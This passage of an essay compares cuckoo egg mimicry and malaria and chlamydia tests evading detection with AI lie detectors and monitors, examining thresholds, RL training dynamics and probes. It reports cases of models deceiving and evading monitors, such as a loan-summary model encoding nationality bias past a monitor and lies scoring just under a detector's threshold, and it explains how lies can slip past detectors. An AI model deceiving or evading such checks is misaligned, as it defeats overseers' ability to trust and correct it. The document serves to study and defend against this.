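P · F(d) · A > (1 − P) · H(d) · B

P is the share of eggs that are foreign. F(d) and H(d) measure how common a difference of size d is among foreign eggs and among the host's own. A is the cost of accepting a foreign egg, and B is the cost of rejecting one's own. The threshold is the value of d at which the two sides are equal. If cuckoos become more common, P rises and the host should also reject eggs that differ less from its own. If cuckoos become better mimics, F(d) and H(d) overlap more, and any threshold will produce more mistakes.

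Davies gives a worked example for reed warblers that face good mimics. A pair that accepts every egg keeps four eggs if no cuckoo visits and loses them all if one does. A pair that tries to reject cuckoo eggs picks the wrong egg 30% of the time. When a cuckoo has visited, a correct pick saves 2.5 eggs on average, because the cuckoo removed one and the warblers crack another half an egg during the ejection. The pair therefore averages 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 eggs after a cuckoo's visit. If no cuckoo has visited, its mistakes reduce the average from 4 to about 3.6.

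Rejection therefore gains 1.75 eggs in a parasitised nest and loses 0.4 in any other. The gain and loss balance when cuckoos parasitise 19% of nests (17% without Davies's rounding). Cuckoos parasitised 22% of nests at his study sites one year and 9% the next, and about 6% across Britain, so accepting is usually the better choice. Reed warblers do accept 81% of real cuckoo eggs. When the experimenters put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, which suggests a higher risk, the warblers' rejection of model eggs that resembled their own rose from 3% to 56%.

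When deceivers are rare, even a very accurate detector may do more harm than good. Lindholm (1999), in *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, calculated the highest error rate at which rejecting eggs still benefits warblers that correctly reject 19% of mimetic cuckoo eggs. If cuckoos parasitise 1% of nests, rejection is beneficial only if warblers throw out one of their own eggs in no more than about one unparasitised nest in 190. By the same formula, the limit is about one nest in 30 at a parasitism rate of 6%, and one in seven at 22%.

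A developer who chooses the score at which a lie detector flags a response faces the same trade-off. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and a missed lie does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the detector should flag a response only if its score is at least about 20 times as common among lies as among honest answers. The developer has to estimate the rate of lying and the harm done by each kind of error, whereas natural selection adjusts the warblers' threshold, because birds that use a bad one leave fewer young.

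Tests have mostly supported the rule. Scharf and colleagues found 45 papers that derived a hypothesis directly from Reeve's models, and about four fifths of the results agreed with it. Honeybees, for example, let more strangers into the hive when nectar is plentiful and robbery does them less harm. Paper wasps living with a parasitic relative were an exception. The model predicted that they would become stricter towards intruders, but they made more mistakes of both kinds, possibly because the parasite manipulates how they recognise each other.

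A more basic objection is that false alarms may be too rare to matter. *Egg rejection in blackbirds Turdus merula* argues that being able to reject eggs usually does hosts no measurable harm, and that only one study of blackbirds has recorded the birds rejecting their own eggs in unparasitised nests. A host that never makes this mistake can safely reject anything odd. The trade-off should matter most for hosts of good mimics, whose eggs overlap in appearance with the hosts' own. *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* reports that these warblers rejected most poor matches but accepted every egg from another member of their own species. This may be because wrongly rejecting their own egg would harm them more than accepting a foreign one, or simply because they have an inborn or learned template of what their eggs look like.

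A host can also recognise a foreign egg but be unwilling to reject it. At Llangorse Lake in Wales, where cuckoos don't parasitise reed warblers, Lindholm saw warblers hammer at solid model eggs, sometimes up to 100 times in half an hour, and many then accepted the egg. They were readier to reject one of their own eggs when she painted it brown, because they could break it. She concludes that warblers there recognise foreign eggs about as well as those at a parasitised site, but are less willing to act. Likewise, a detector can raise fewer alarms because its threshold has changed, even if it still distinguishes honest cases from deceptive ones equally well.

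Hosts can also reduce the overlap by making their own eggs more distinctive, as the prinias in Spottiswoode and Stevens's study did. Simulations in *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* suggest that it helps if eggs come in clearly separate types. Suppose half the females in a species lay plain eggs and half lay spotted ones. Each female can reject eggs of the other type without rejecting any of her own, and a parasite that lays at random will fail half the time. Developers might similarly make honest work easier to recognise, for example by requiring a coding assistant to submit a record of every changed file, produced by software it can't edit.

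### What hosts learn from an encounter

A host's threshold can change within its lifetime as well as over generations. Xu, Servedio and colleagues (2023), in *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, tested this on American robins, whose nests the brown-headed cowbird parasitises. They put a model egg in each nest, painted to look like either a cowbird's egg or a robin's. Within a day, the robins threw out 21 of 24 cowbird-like eggs and 2 of 21 robin-like ones. The researchers removed any that remained and then added a deep blue egg, a type that robins reject about half the time.

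Robins that had first received a cowbird-like egg rejected the blue one in 18 of 23 nests, compared with 9 of 20 for those that had first received a robin-like egg. The samples are small, and no group received only the blue egg. But in earlier studies robins rejected such eggs 42% or 54% of the time, and the second group's 45% falls within that range. This suggests that the cowbird-like egg made robins stricter, rather than that the robin-like egg made them more lenient. *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* reports that experience also affects egg rejection in cuckoo hosts.

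Xu and colleagues then built a mathematical model of how such learning affects evolution. Learning might slow the arms race, since a host that can learn to discriminate has less need to inherit the ability. In the model, each host lays two clutches in her life. She compares the two largest eggs in her nest, and the more they differ in size, the more likely she is to throw out the larger one. Size stands in for any visible trait. Once she has thrown out an egg, she becomes stricter with her second clutch. Her daughters inherit her original threshold but not what she learned.

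After at least 1,000 simulated generations, more learning had led to stricter inherited thresholds. It had also led to closer mimicry, as long as cowbirds were fairly scarce (two females for every 100 hosts). Learning thus sped up the arms race instead of replacing it, because poor mimics did worse against the stricter hosts.

The trend reversed when learning was very strong. Cowbird eggs evolved past the best match and became smaller than host eggs, so mimicry worsened again. Strict hosts then threw out more of their own eggs, and evolution began to favour laxer thresholds. When cowbirds were more common, their eggs overshot at any level of learning. This partly reflects the assumption that hosts check only the largest egg. Xu and colleagues expect that real hosts would start rejecting unusually small eggs instead.

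In the model, a host becomes stricter after throwing out any egg, even one of her own, because she learns from her judgement whether or not it was correct. Selection on the inherited threshold depends on how many young she raises, so it can correct a lineage whose learning does more harm than good.

### Which side is under more pressure

According to Dawkins and Krebs's life-dinner principle, selection is stronger on the side with more to lose from an encounter. Its strength also depends on how often each side meets the other. Davies's figures for reed warblers show how unequal the two sides can be. The warblers reject poorly matching eggs in 69% of nests but accept 81% of real cuckoo eggs, so a well-matched cuckoo egg is about 2.6 times as likely to be accepted as a poorly matched one.

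The warblers have much less to gain. If cuckoos parasitise 6% of nests, a pair that accepts everything keeps 3.76 eggs on average. A pair with flawless recognition would also save the three remaining eggs in each parasitised nest, raising the average to 3.94, an advantage of about 5%. Cuckoos are under stronger selection because they have more to gain from each improvement, but that doesn't guarantee they will stay ahead, because evolution can only work with the variation that exists.

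During a training run with a fixed detector, only the policy adapts. Missed lies harm users and developers, and the detector improves only if those people notice them.

### When the detector can't evolve

Deception can become subtler even when the detector, unlike a warbler, does not reproduce and pass on its improvements. In medicine and farming, organisms have adapted to detectors that people designed or applied.

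In much of Africa, health workers diagnose malaria with rapid blood tests. Most of these tests detect histidine-rich protein 2 (HRP2), which the parasite *Plasmodium falciparum* releases into the blood. Some parasites have lost the hrp2 gene but still cause malaria. A patient who carries only these parasites can test negative and go untreated, which gives mosquitoes more time to pick up the parasites and spread them.

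Eritrea had used such tests for roughly a decade when some patients whose parasites were visible under a microscope began to test negative. *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs* (Berhane, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) reports that 31 of 50 infected patients at two Eritrean hospitals carried parasites without the gene. These patients had about as many parasites in their blood as the others, so losing the gene had not obviously weakened the parasite. Eritrea switched to other tests in 2016.

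Feleke, Reichert and colleagues surveyed 12,572 people in border regions of neighbouring Ethiopia for *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* (2021). They estimated that HRP2 tests would miss 9.7% of falciparum cases because the parasites lacked the hrp2 gene. The parasite also makes a similar protein, HRP3, which can trigger the test. The gene for HRP3 seems to have disappeared earlier, on several separate occasions, while a single form of the hrp2 deletion had spread recently through every region in the survey. Feleke and colleagues attribute that spread to strong selection from treating only people who test positive.

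Watson, Slater and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the drivers of the spread of Plasmodium falciparum hrp2 gene deletions*, found that this selection is strongest where malaria is rare and many patients seek treatment. Some invented numbers help to explain why. Suppose one infection in five leads to a test, and treatment prevents 90% of the transmission that would have followed. An ordinary parasite then causes 0.82 times as many new infections as one that the test always misses, so the undetectable kind has a 22% advantage in each round of transmission. If it starts at 0.1% of infections, it reaches half after about 35 rounds, or just under seven years if each takes ten weeks.

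Where malaria is common, many patients carry several strains at once. If four fifths of those with an undetectable strain also carry an ordinary one, the ordinary strain triggers the test and treatment kills both. The undetectable strain's advantage then drops to about 4%, and the same spread takes about 31 years.

The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends that a country change its tests once gene deletions cause HRP2 tests to miss more than 5% of falciparum cases among people with symptoms. The obvious alternatives detect another parasite protein but are generally less sensitive. At around 5%, HRP2 tests begin to miss more cases because of the deletions than the alternatives would miss because of their lower sensitivity. The WHO's rule is also a kind of acceptance threshold, but it determines when to replace a detector.

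Chlamydia bacteria evaded tests in a similar way. In 2006 a laboratory in the Swedish county of Halland noticed that it was finding about a quarter fewer infections than a year earlier. Ripa and Nilsson (2006), in *A variant of Chlamydia trachomatis with deletion in cryptic plasmid*, traced the decline to a strain that lacked a short stretch of DNA. Tests from two large manufacturers, Abbott and Roche, worked by detecting that stretch, so people with the new strain tested negative, received no treatment and could go on infecting others.

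Herrmann and colleagues (2008), in *Emergence and spread of Chlamydia trachomatis variant, Sweden*, found the strain across the country. Its genetic uniformity suggested it had emerged recently, so it had probably spread within a few years. It was more common in counties that had used the affected tests. Laboratories switched to tests that could detect it, and the manufacturers redesigned the affected tests to target a second stretch of DNA as well. The strain's share of infections later fell in the counties where it had been most common.

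The third case took much longer and involved no laboratory. Farmers in China's Yangtze basin weeded their rice paddies by hand, pulling up barnyard grass and leaving whatever looked like rice. *Genomic evidence of human selection on Vavilovian mimicry* (Ye, Tang and colleagues, 2019) compared the genomes of barnyard grass that resembles rice and barnyard grass that doesn't. The mimics grow upright, as rice seedlings do, instead of spreading outwards. Ye and colleagues estimate that the mimics split from the other population about 1,000 years ago, and found signs of selection near many genes that affect a plant's shape. Herbicides that harm the weed but spare the rice later gave farmers a different kind of detector, and barnyard grass has since evolved resistance to many of them.

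None of these detectors reproduced, but the deceivers still adapted to them. Deceivers can adapt as long as they have heritable variation and the detector's decisions affect which variants spread. The detector needs to change only for further rounds of adaptation. Once a parasite has lost the proteins that a test detects, that test no longer selects for better hiding. The barnyard grass resembles rice when farmers weed, but its flower heads still make it recognisable later in the season. Similarly, many of the lies told by Cundy and Gleave's policies scored just below the detector's threshold, and lower scores would not have increased the reward from the detector.

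The parasites without hrp2 and the Swedish chlamydia strain also differ from mimics because they evade tests by removing a signal instead of copying one. A language model could do either, by making a lie sound more like an honest answer or by avoiding the words that a detector has learned to associate with lying.

### What a designer can do

Warblers can improve their recognition only by inheriting slightly different thresholds or by learning. A company that makes medical tests can look for a different molecule in the next version. AI developers could likewise replace a classifier that reads a model's answers with one that checks which files the model changed.

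Developers can also combine detectors, as the makers of chlamydia tests did when they added a second target. If a bacterium loses each target once in a million divisions, and the losses are independent, it loses both at once about once in a trillion. Similarly, if two lie detectors each miss one lie in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, only one lie in a million gets past both. A run of 150,000 responses then has at most a 14% chance of containing such a lie.

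How developers combine the penalties could determine whether this works. If each detector subtracts its own penalty, a lie that evades only one is penalised less than a lie that both catch. Training can then reinforce lies that evade one detector and later find some that also evade the other. If the penalty is the same whether one or both detectors flag a response, a lie gains nothing until it evades both. As with tests used as filters, though, a second detector adds little protection if it looks for similar signs to the first.

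Developers can also keep a detector secret by not using it in training. A warbler can't do the same, because rejecting an egg affects which cuckoos reproduce.

A developer can train another model to evade a detector, then use the successful attempts to improve the detector. Merkelbach and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Adversarial Training Makes Scheming Monitors Harder to Evade*, found that retraining a monitor this way also made it harder to deceive for attackers that were not used in its training.

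### Finding out what the detector missed

Designers can correct a detector only after they learn that it has missed something. In Eritrea, they could find missed malaria cases by checking the same blood under a microscope, and untreated patients often got sicker. Chlamydia often causes no symptoms, so the missed cases in Sweden came to light through an unexplained drop in recorded infections. A model's subtle lie may leave even less evidence, because nobody has a reason to check it if the user believes it and nothing obviously goes wrong.

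Developers therefore test detectors on examples already labelled as honest or deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that the field doesn't yet have the examples it needs. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve something. This is narrower than the deception of a cuckoo's egg, and much harder to label. In the DolusChat dataset, anyone can compare an answer with the facts in the conversation. To label a response as strategic deception, a labeller also has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to do.

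It can also be hard to tell whether an animal means to deceive. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. One could find out by watching whether it changes its approach when the owner is clearly sceptical. A stick insect deceives predators through the shape of its body, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will think. Smith and colleagues want detectors that recognise the poker player's kind of deception, and they warn that a detector that works on simpler kinds may miss it.

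One example from Smith and colleagues is an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues that resembles the case considered here. A model summarised loan applications, and another copy of it made decisions based on the summaries. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor and still influenced the decisions. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a detector of strategic deception should flag these summaries. The model might be planning to conceal its reasons, or it might just have acquired a habit of harsher wording. A developer could find out whether the penalty had produced evasion without settling this, but someone labelling examples for such a detector would have to settle it.

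To get clearer examples, researchers often place a model in a story that encourages it to lie. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the US president whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, replied that all was well, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. The answer counts as a lie under the benchmark's rules, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone. When they asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher.

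A prompt can also change what a model believes, so that a false statement is no longer a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to admit that it wasn't. Instructing it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. In that case, training a detector to flag Gemini's answers would teach the detector to treat an honest mistake as deception.

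Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by reading the model's chain of thought, since a response is fairly easy to label when the model has written out a plan to deceive. But a model may deceive without writing down a plan, and those responses will be labelled honest if the labels are based only on its written reasoning. Suppose a model deceives in 100 responses and states its intention in 80 of them. A detector catches 76 of those 80 but only 2 of the other 20. Its true positive rate is 78%, but measured against these labels it appears to be 95%. The 2 deceptive responses it caught without a stated intention also appear to be false alarms, so retraining the detector on these labels would make it less likely to catch such cases.

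Now suppose penalties reduce the stated cases from 80 to 20 and leave the 20 unspoken ones unchanged. If the detector's catch rates stay the same, it catches 19 of the stated cases and 2 of the unspoken ones, or just over half of the total. Its true positive rate measured against the labels is still 95%, so a developer would see far fewer lies and a detector that appears excellent.

Smith and colleagues consider several other solutions and find each useful but incomplete. Researchers could look for statements that a model believes to be false, instead of for an intention to deceive. This would give them more examples, but they would still need to know what the model believes. They could also train models to deceive, but they still wouldn't know whether a model had acquired a deceptive aim or only a habit of answering wrongly when a trigger appears.

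In practice, language models often help with the labelling. *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors*, for example, describes a project that uses several to help decide which cases really involve scheming. It trains its monitors on a narrower range of situations than they will later face, to imitate what developers have to do. If the labelling models and the monitor overlook the same kinds of deception, tests based on those labels will not show that the monitor misses them.

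Developers who retrain a detector on responses it has flagged, without checking them independently, face the same risk as the hosts in Xu and colleagues' model. Those hosts became stricter even after throwing out their own eggs, and the ones that threw out their own eggs too often left fewer young. A detector trained on its own mistakes will keep making them until someone obtains better labels.

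## Payoffs that depend on how common deception is

A cuckoo does best among hosts that seldom meet cuckoos, because few of them will reject a strange egg. As cuckoos multiply, hosts that reject strange eggs leave more young, and each cuckoo egg becomes less likely to survive. The payoff to a cuckoo is frequency-dependent, meaning it depends on how common cuckoos are. When rarity is an advantage, a deceiver that has almost vanished can recover, because its victims have stopped guarding against it.

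### The advantage of an unusual egg

The rufescent prinia lays four types of egg: plain white, plain blue, spotted white and spotted blue. The plaintive cuckoo, which parasitises it, seems to lay only the spotted types. *How can distinct egg polymorphism be maintained in the rufescent prinia* (Liang, Yang and Takasu, 2017) uses a mathematical model to study how this variety can last. In the model, daughters inherit their mother's egg type and cuckoos lay in a random 5% of nests. A prinia accepts 80% of cuckoo eggs that match her own, 10% of those that differ in either colour or spotting, and 1% of those that differ in both.

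If 70% of prinias laid plain white eggs and 10% laid each of the other types, then with those acceptance rates, prinias would accept 58% of plain white cuckoo eggs but only 11% of spotted blue ones. Cuckoos that lay plain white eggs would therefore multiply. Once 70% of cuckoos laid them, prinias with plain white eggs would lose 2.9% of their broods to cuckoos, and prinias with spotted blue eggs would lose 0.5%. The rarer host eggs would then have the advantage, so plain white eggs would become less common among prinias, and then among cuckoos.

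The long-run outcome depends on how often mutation changes a bird's egg type. If each trait mutates more than about once in 500 births, the four types settle at equal shares in both species. If mutation is rarer, their shares keep rising and falling in cycles of about 100 generations. The cycles lengthen as parasitism falls, and would take about twice as long if cuckoos used a quarter as many nests. The swings are larger among cuckoos because selection on them is stronger. Mimicry doesn't keep improving in either case, since both species have the same four types throughout.

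The model also implies that the current mix can't last. If cuckoos lay only spotted eggs, prinias with plain eggs should take over, and any cuckoos that laid plain eggs should then spread. Liang and colleagues suggest that some of these cuckoos may already exist but be too rare to appear in a small sample. They had no records of how the egg types had changed over time, so the cycles are a prediction.

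### Defences without an enemy

If a defence lowers fitness when it isn't needed, selection should remove it once the threat is gone. This can be tested in the village weaver, an African bird whose eggs look different from one female to the next. In Africa, the diederik cuckoo mimics the weaver's eggs. People took weavers to Hispaniola more than 200 years ago and to Mauritius in 1886, and neither island has a parasite that mimics their eggs. The Hispaniolan birds have since had more than 100 generations without one, and the Mauritian birds about 60.

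Lahti (2005), in *Evolution of bird eggs in the absence of cuckoo parasitism*, examined the eggs, and Lahti (2006), in *Persistence of Egg Recognition in the Absence of Cuckoo Brood Parasitism*, tested whether the birds could still recognise foreign ones. On both islands, eggs within a clutch had become more varied and different females' eggs had become more alike, so the eggs had lost much of their value as a signature.

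For the recognition test, Lahti replaced one egg in each nest with another weaver's egg and checked later whether the host had rejected it. When one bird's eggs were spotted and the other's were not, weavers in The Gambia rejected 55% of the foreign eggs and weavers on Hispaniola only 15%. But foreign eggs on Hispaniola also looked more like the host's own, which made them harder to recognise. So Lahti painted some eggs there in colours found in Africa, and took South African eggs to Mauritius. He found no difference between island and African birds in how likely they were to reject an egg that differed from their own by a given amount in colour and spotting.

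One explanation is that the ability to recognise foreign eggs is little burden when there are none, whereas a female puts pigment on every egg she lays. *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes* describes the same combination in another cuckoo host that breeds without parasites. The reed warblers at Wicken Fen, however, came to reject far fewer eggs within three decades as cuckoos became scarce. A defence can therefore fade quickly through changes in behaviour, or persist unused for a century or more.

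Researchers can also easily misjudge whether a defence has lapsed. An earlier team found that Hispaniolan weavers rejected about 15% of differing eggs, and a later team reported 67.5%. The later team concluded that the birds had regained a lost ability within 16 years, after another parasite reached the island. But from a single set of experiments, Lahti obtained 15% when selecting test eggs as the earlier team had and 64% when selecting them as the later team had. The apparent recovery may therefore have come from the choice of eggs. A lie detector's measured catch rate can similarly depend on which lies developers choose to test it with.

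### Arms races that turn into cycles

Bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them, evolve fast enough for researchers to watch many rounds of adaptation, and stored samples let researchers test phages against bacteria from earlier and later in the experiment. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* describes two patterns these tests can reveal. In an arms race, bacteria evolve resistance to a wider range of phages, and phages evolve to infect a wider range of bacteria. Under fluctuating selection, each side does best against opponents from the recent past and worse against older ones, because it loses old abilities as it gains new ones.

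Laboratory experiments often find arms races, and the review cites work by Buckling and Rainey as an example. But Hall, Scanlan and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, studied the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and one of its phages, and found that the arms race slowed over time while fluctuating selection continued and became more important. They suggest that this may be common, because generalists are often at a disadvantage. A phage that can infect every strain may reproduce less well on the current strain than a specialist does.

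Some arms races stop early. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* reports that in early experiments, after at most one and a half rounds of adaptation and counter-adaptation, *Escherichia coli* evolved a resistance that the phage could not overcome. Conditions also affect how hosts and parasites coevolve. In *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015) found fluctuating selection when they grew bacteria and phages in soil, but an arms race when they mixed the soil, which should expose bacteria to more phages. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues, in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, found that extra nutrients also shifted populations away from fluctuating selection.

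Developers could run a similar test on AI models by checking each release's responses with detectors from earlier and later releases. In a steady arms race, old detectors would catch less and less. If deception were cycling, an old detector might catch lies that the newest one misses, so it would be worth keeping.

### Why a fixed detector doesn't bring deception back

Cycling requires a behaviour's payoff to rise when the behaviour becomes rare. That doesn't happen if the detector and scoring rule stay the same throughout training. A lie the detector always misses earns 2 whether it makes up one response in 1,000 or nine in ten, and one it always catches earns −1 at any frequency.

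Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the consequences for models that learn from an unreliable checker. They divide responses into good and bad, and assume that the checker makes each kind of error at a constant rate. If p is the share of bad responses, then

rate of change of p = −η · J · p²(1 − p)² / σ

J is the checker's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive as long as both kinds of response occur. Bad responses therefore become rarer if J is positive and more common if J is negative, whatever the value of p, which affects only the speed of the change. When Rad and colleagues trained a model to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

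Their checker rewards every accepted response equally, whereas in the earlier example an uncaught lie earns more than an honest answer, which moves the boundary from zero to one third. How common lying is doesn't change whether it earns more than honesty, so once honesty has taken over, the reward does nothing to restore deception.

KL regularisation gives some help to behaviours that have become rare. Its penalty, b log(πᵢ/pᵢ), becomes a bonus when a behaviour is less common than it was in the reference model. In the earlier table, crude lies fell from 9.9% to 0.2% of responses at b = 0.5. By then the bonus was 1.95, just enough to offset their lower reward and stop the decline. However, the bonus pulls the policy back towards its original mix of behaviours, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone has become less vigilant.

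### How GRPO treats a rare response

GRPO, the on-policy method in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, usually adds a step to the update rule given earlier. After subtracting the group's average reward from a response's reward, it divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The result, called the response's advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces that response.

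Take a group of G responses in which one scores 1 and the rest score 0. The average is 1/G and the standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G, so the better response has an advantage of

(1 − 1/G) ÷ (√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1)

For 16 responses that is 3.9. If half the group scores 1, each of those responses has an advantage of only 1. A general formula by Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, √((1 − p)/p) for a success rate of p, gives the same two values. We can use it to fill in the cases between them:

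| Better responses among 16 | Advantage of each | Advantage of each without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

(The figures are slightly lower if the software uses the sample standard deviation, as in a derivation in *SPPO* (2026). The 3.9 becomes 3.75.)

In the middle column, the size of the difference in reward doesn't affect the advantage. A subtle lie that scores 1.01 among 15 honest answers that score 1 has the same advantage, 3.9, as one that scores 2. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that dividing by the standard deviation can ruin training on long tasks where success is rare. If every attempt in a group fails, a tiny secondary reward accounts for most of the variation, and the division magnifies it. Some developers leave the division out. According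 to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this makes the advantage of a lone success nearly three times smaller in a group of eight, and up to ten times smaller in groups of 64 to 128.

So GRPO reinforces each copy of a successful deception more strongly while it is rare. But it also strongly reinforces a lone honest answer among 15 caught lies, and a lone caught lie among 15 honest answers has an advantage of −3.9. The division affects how fast a rare behaviour spreads or disappears, but not whether training reinforces it. Eight responses with an advantage of 1 also have more combined influence than one response with an advantage of 3.9. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that an update based on a single success is noisy. In a test on school mathematics with a model of about a billion weights, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric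 Verifier Costs* (2026) found little difference in accuracy between versions of GRPO with and without the division, though accuracy is weak evidence of what happens to rare behaviours.

Rewards for diversity are closer to what happens with prinia eggs. Some developers give a bonus to responses that differ from the rest of their group, to stop a model from giving the same answer every time. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO weakens such bonuses. An unusual response also makes the others in its group more distinctive, which raises their rewards and therefore the average that the unusual response is compared with. As a result, the bonus does nothing in groups of two and keeps three sevenths of its intended weight in groups of eight.

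Even a weakened bonus can sustain lying that would otherwise disappear. Suppose a detector catches 40% of lies, so that a lie earns an average reward of 0.8 and an honest answer earns 1. Each answer also gets a bonus of 0.5 times the share of the group that behaves differently, counting honesty and lying as the two behaviours. With no regularisation and no division by the standard deviation, the formulas by Gao and colleagues imply that GRPO with groups of eight would settle at 27% lies, compared with 40% if the bonus had its full weight and none without the bonus. These are calculated end points, and Gao and colleagues didn't study deception.

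### Detectors that learn from what they catch

How common a kind of lie is doesn't affect a fixed detector's chance of catching it, but it may if developers retrain the detector on the lies it catches. If they review 100,000 responses between releases, a kind of lie that makes up 1% of them and is caught 95% of the time would supply 950 examples for retraining. A kind that makes up 0.01% and is caught 20% of the time would supply two. The next detector would probably get better at catching the first kind and hardly improve on the second. If the second kind then spread, it would supply more examples and become easier to catch.

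This could hold a kind of lie at a low but stable frequency. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector trained on n examples of a lie catches a share n/(n + 50) of them. With the earlier payoffs, lying and honesty do equally well when the detector catches one third of lies, which takes 25 examples. At that catch rate, 25 caught lies mean 75 told, or 0.075% of the 100,000 responses. If the lie were rarer, it would have a higher payoff than honesty and spread, and if it were more common, it would have a lower payoff and decline. Reviewing a million responses would lower the balance point to 0.0075%. Because the detector changes only between releases, the frequency might swing around that point instead of settling.

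A detector retrained only on recent cases may also lose the ability to recognise a kind of lie that has disappeared, because the new data contain no examples of it. The old lie could then return, as old egg types do in the prinia model. Weavers kept their ability to recognise foreign eggs for a hundred generations without needing it, but a retrained classifier is not guaranteed to keep its abilities in this way. Developers can easily guard against this loss by keeping old examples in the training data or by running the old detector alongside the new one.

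### Why scrutiny falls when lies are rare

Developers also change how much attention they pay to a detector's warnings. The detector may be just as accurate as before, yet become less useful as deception becomes rarer. If q is the share of responses that are deceptive, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, Bayes' rule gives

share of flags that are correct = qt / (qt + (1 − q)f)

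For a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the results are:

| Deceptive responses | Flagged lies per 100,000 responses | Flagged honest answers | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |

In the first row, almost every flag marks a lie. In the last row, 11 flags in 12 are false alarms, so reviewers may start to skim them, and a manager might raise the detector's threshold or move the reviewers to other work. If nobody reviews the flags before the penalty applies, 11 penalties in 12 fall on honest answers, which gives developers a reason to reduce the penalty.

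Suppose the model loses reward for a flagged lie only if a reviewer confirms it. Lying stops being worthwhile once a third of all lies are caught, and with this detector, reviewers have to check at least 37% of flags to catch that many. If false alarms lead them to check fewer, lying becomes worthwhile again in the next round of training. As lies become more common, a larger share of flags is correct, which gives reviewers a reason to check more of them.

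If catching a lie is worth ten times the effort of checking a flag, checking is worthwhile only when at least one flag in ten is correct, which requires about one response in 800 to be deceptive. Reviewers who checked only when it was worthwhile would stop whenever lying fell below that rate and start again when it rose above it, so lying would tend to settle near that rate or swing around it. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but deception can persist in this way even when the detector is good enough to eliminate it. Developers could avoid this by committing to check half of all flags, however few turn out to be correct. A lie would then have an average payoff of 0.65, less than that of an honest answer, no matter how rare lies became.

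## Detectors that read a model's internals

A reed warbler judges whether an egg is a cuckoo's by its shell and by anything suspicious the bird has seen near the nest. The embryo's genes would identify a cuckoo egg every time, but the warbler can't read them. Developers, however, can record a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while it answers, and build a white-box detector that uses them.

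Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee that a detector will keep working. Some malaria parasites escaped detection by losing the protein that the tests looked for. A white-box detector should keep working under repeated penalties if the model can't deceive well without producing the signal it reads, much as a cuckoo embryo can't discard its cuckoo genes.

### How a linear probe works

The simplest white-box detector is a linear probe, the kind that Cundy and Gleave used. Developers start with labelled examples of honest and deceptive text. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) describes how Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built its examples from simple facts, which the model processed once when instructed to be honest and again when instructed to be dishonest.

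The developers then run the examples through the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every word or word fragment as a list of thousands of numbers. The developers choose a layer and save its list for each example.

Next, they fit one weight to each number, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for lies and low for honest answers:

score = w₀ + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

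The h's are the activations and the w's are the weights. Suppose there were only three activations, with weights of 0.8, −0.5 and 1.2, and that w₀ were −1. A lie with activations of 2, 0.5 and 1 would score 1.6 − 0.25 + 1.2 − 1 = 1.55. An honest answer with activations of 0.5, 1 and 0.2 would score −0.86.

Finally, the developers choose a threshold. They might score a large set of honest responses and pick the score that only 1% of them exceed. Running the probe takes very little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway.

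The score doesn't necessarily measure deception, because the weights pick up whatever separates the two sets of examples. Apollo Research's probe gave much lower scores to ordinary chat than to responses in situations that involved deception, so it may have partly detected the topic of deception instead of the act. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier linear probes on models playing characters with false beliefs. The probes differed mainly in their training data, which determined how well each separated lying from unrelated features.

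### How accurate probes are

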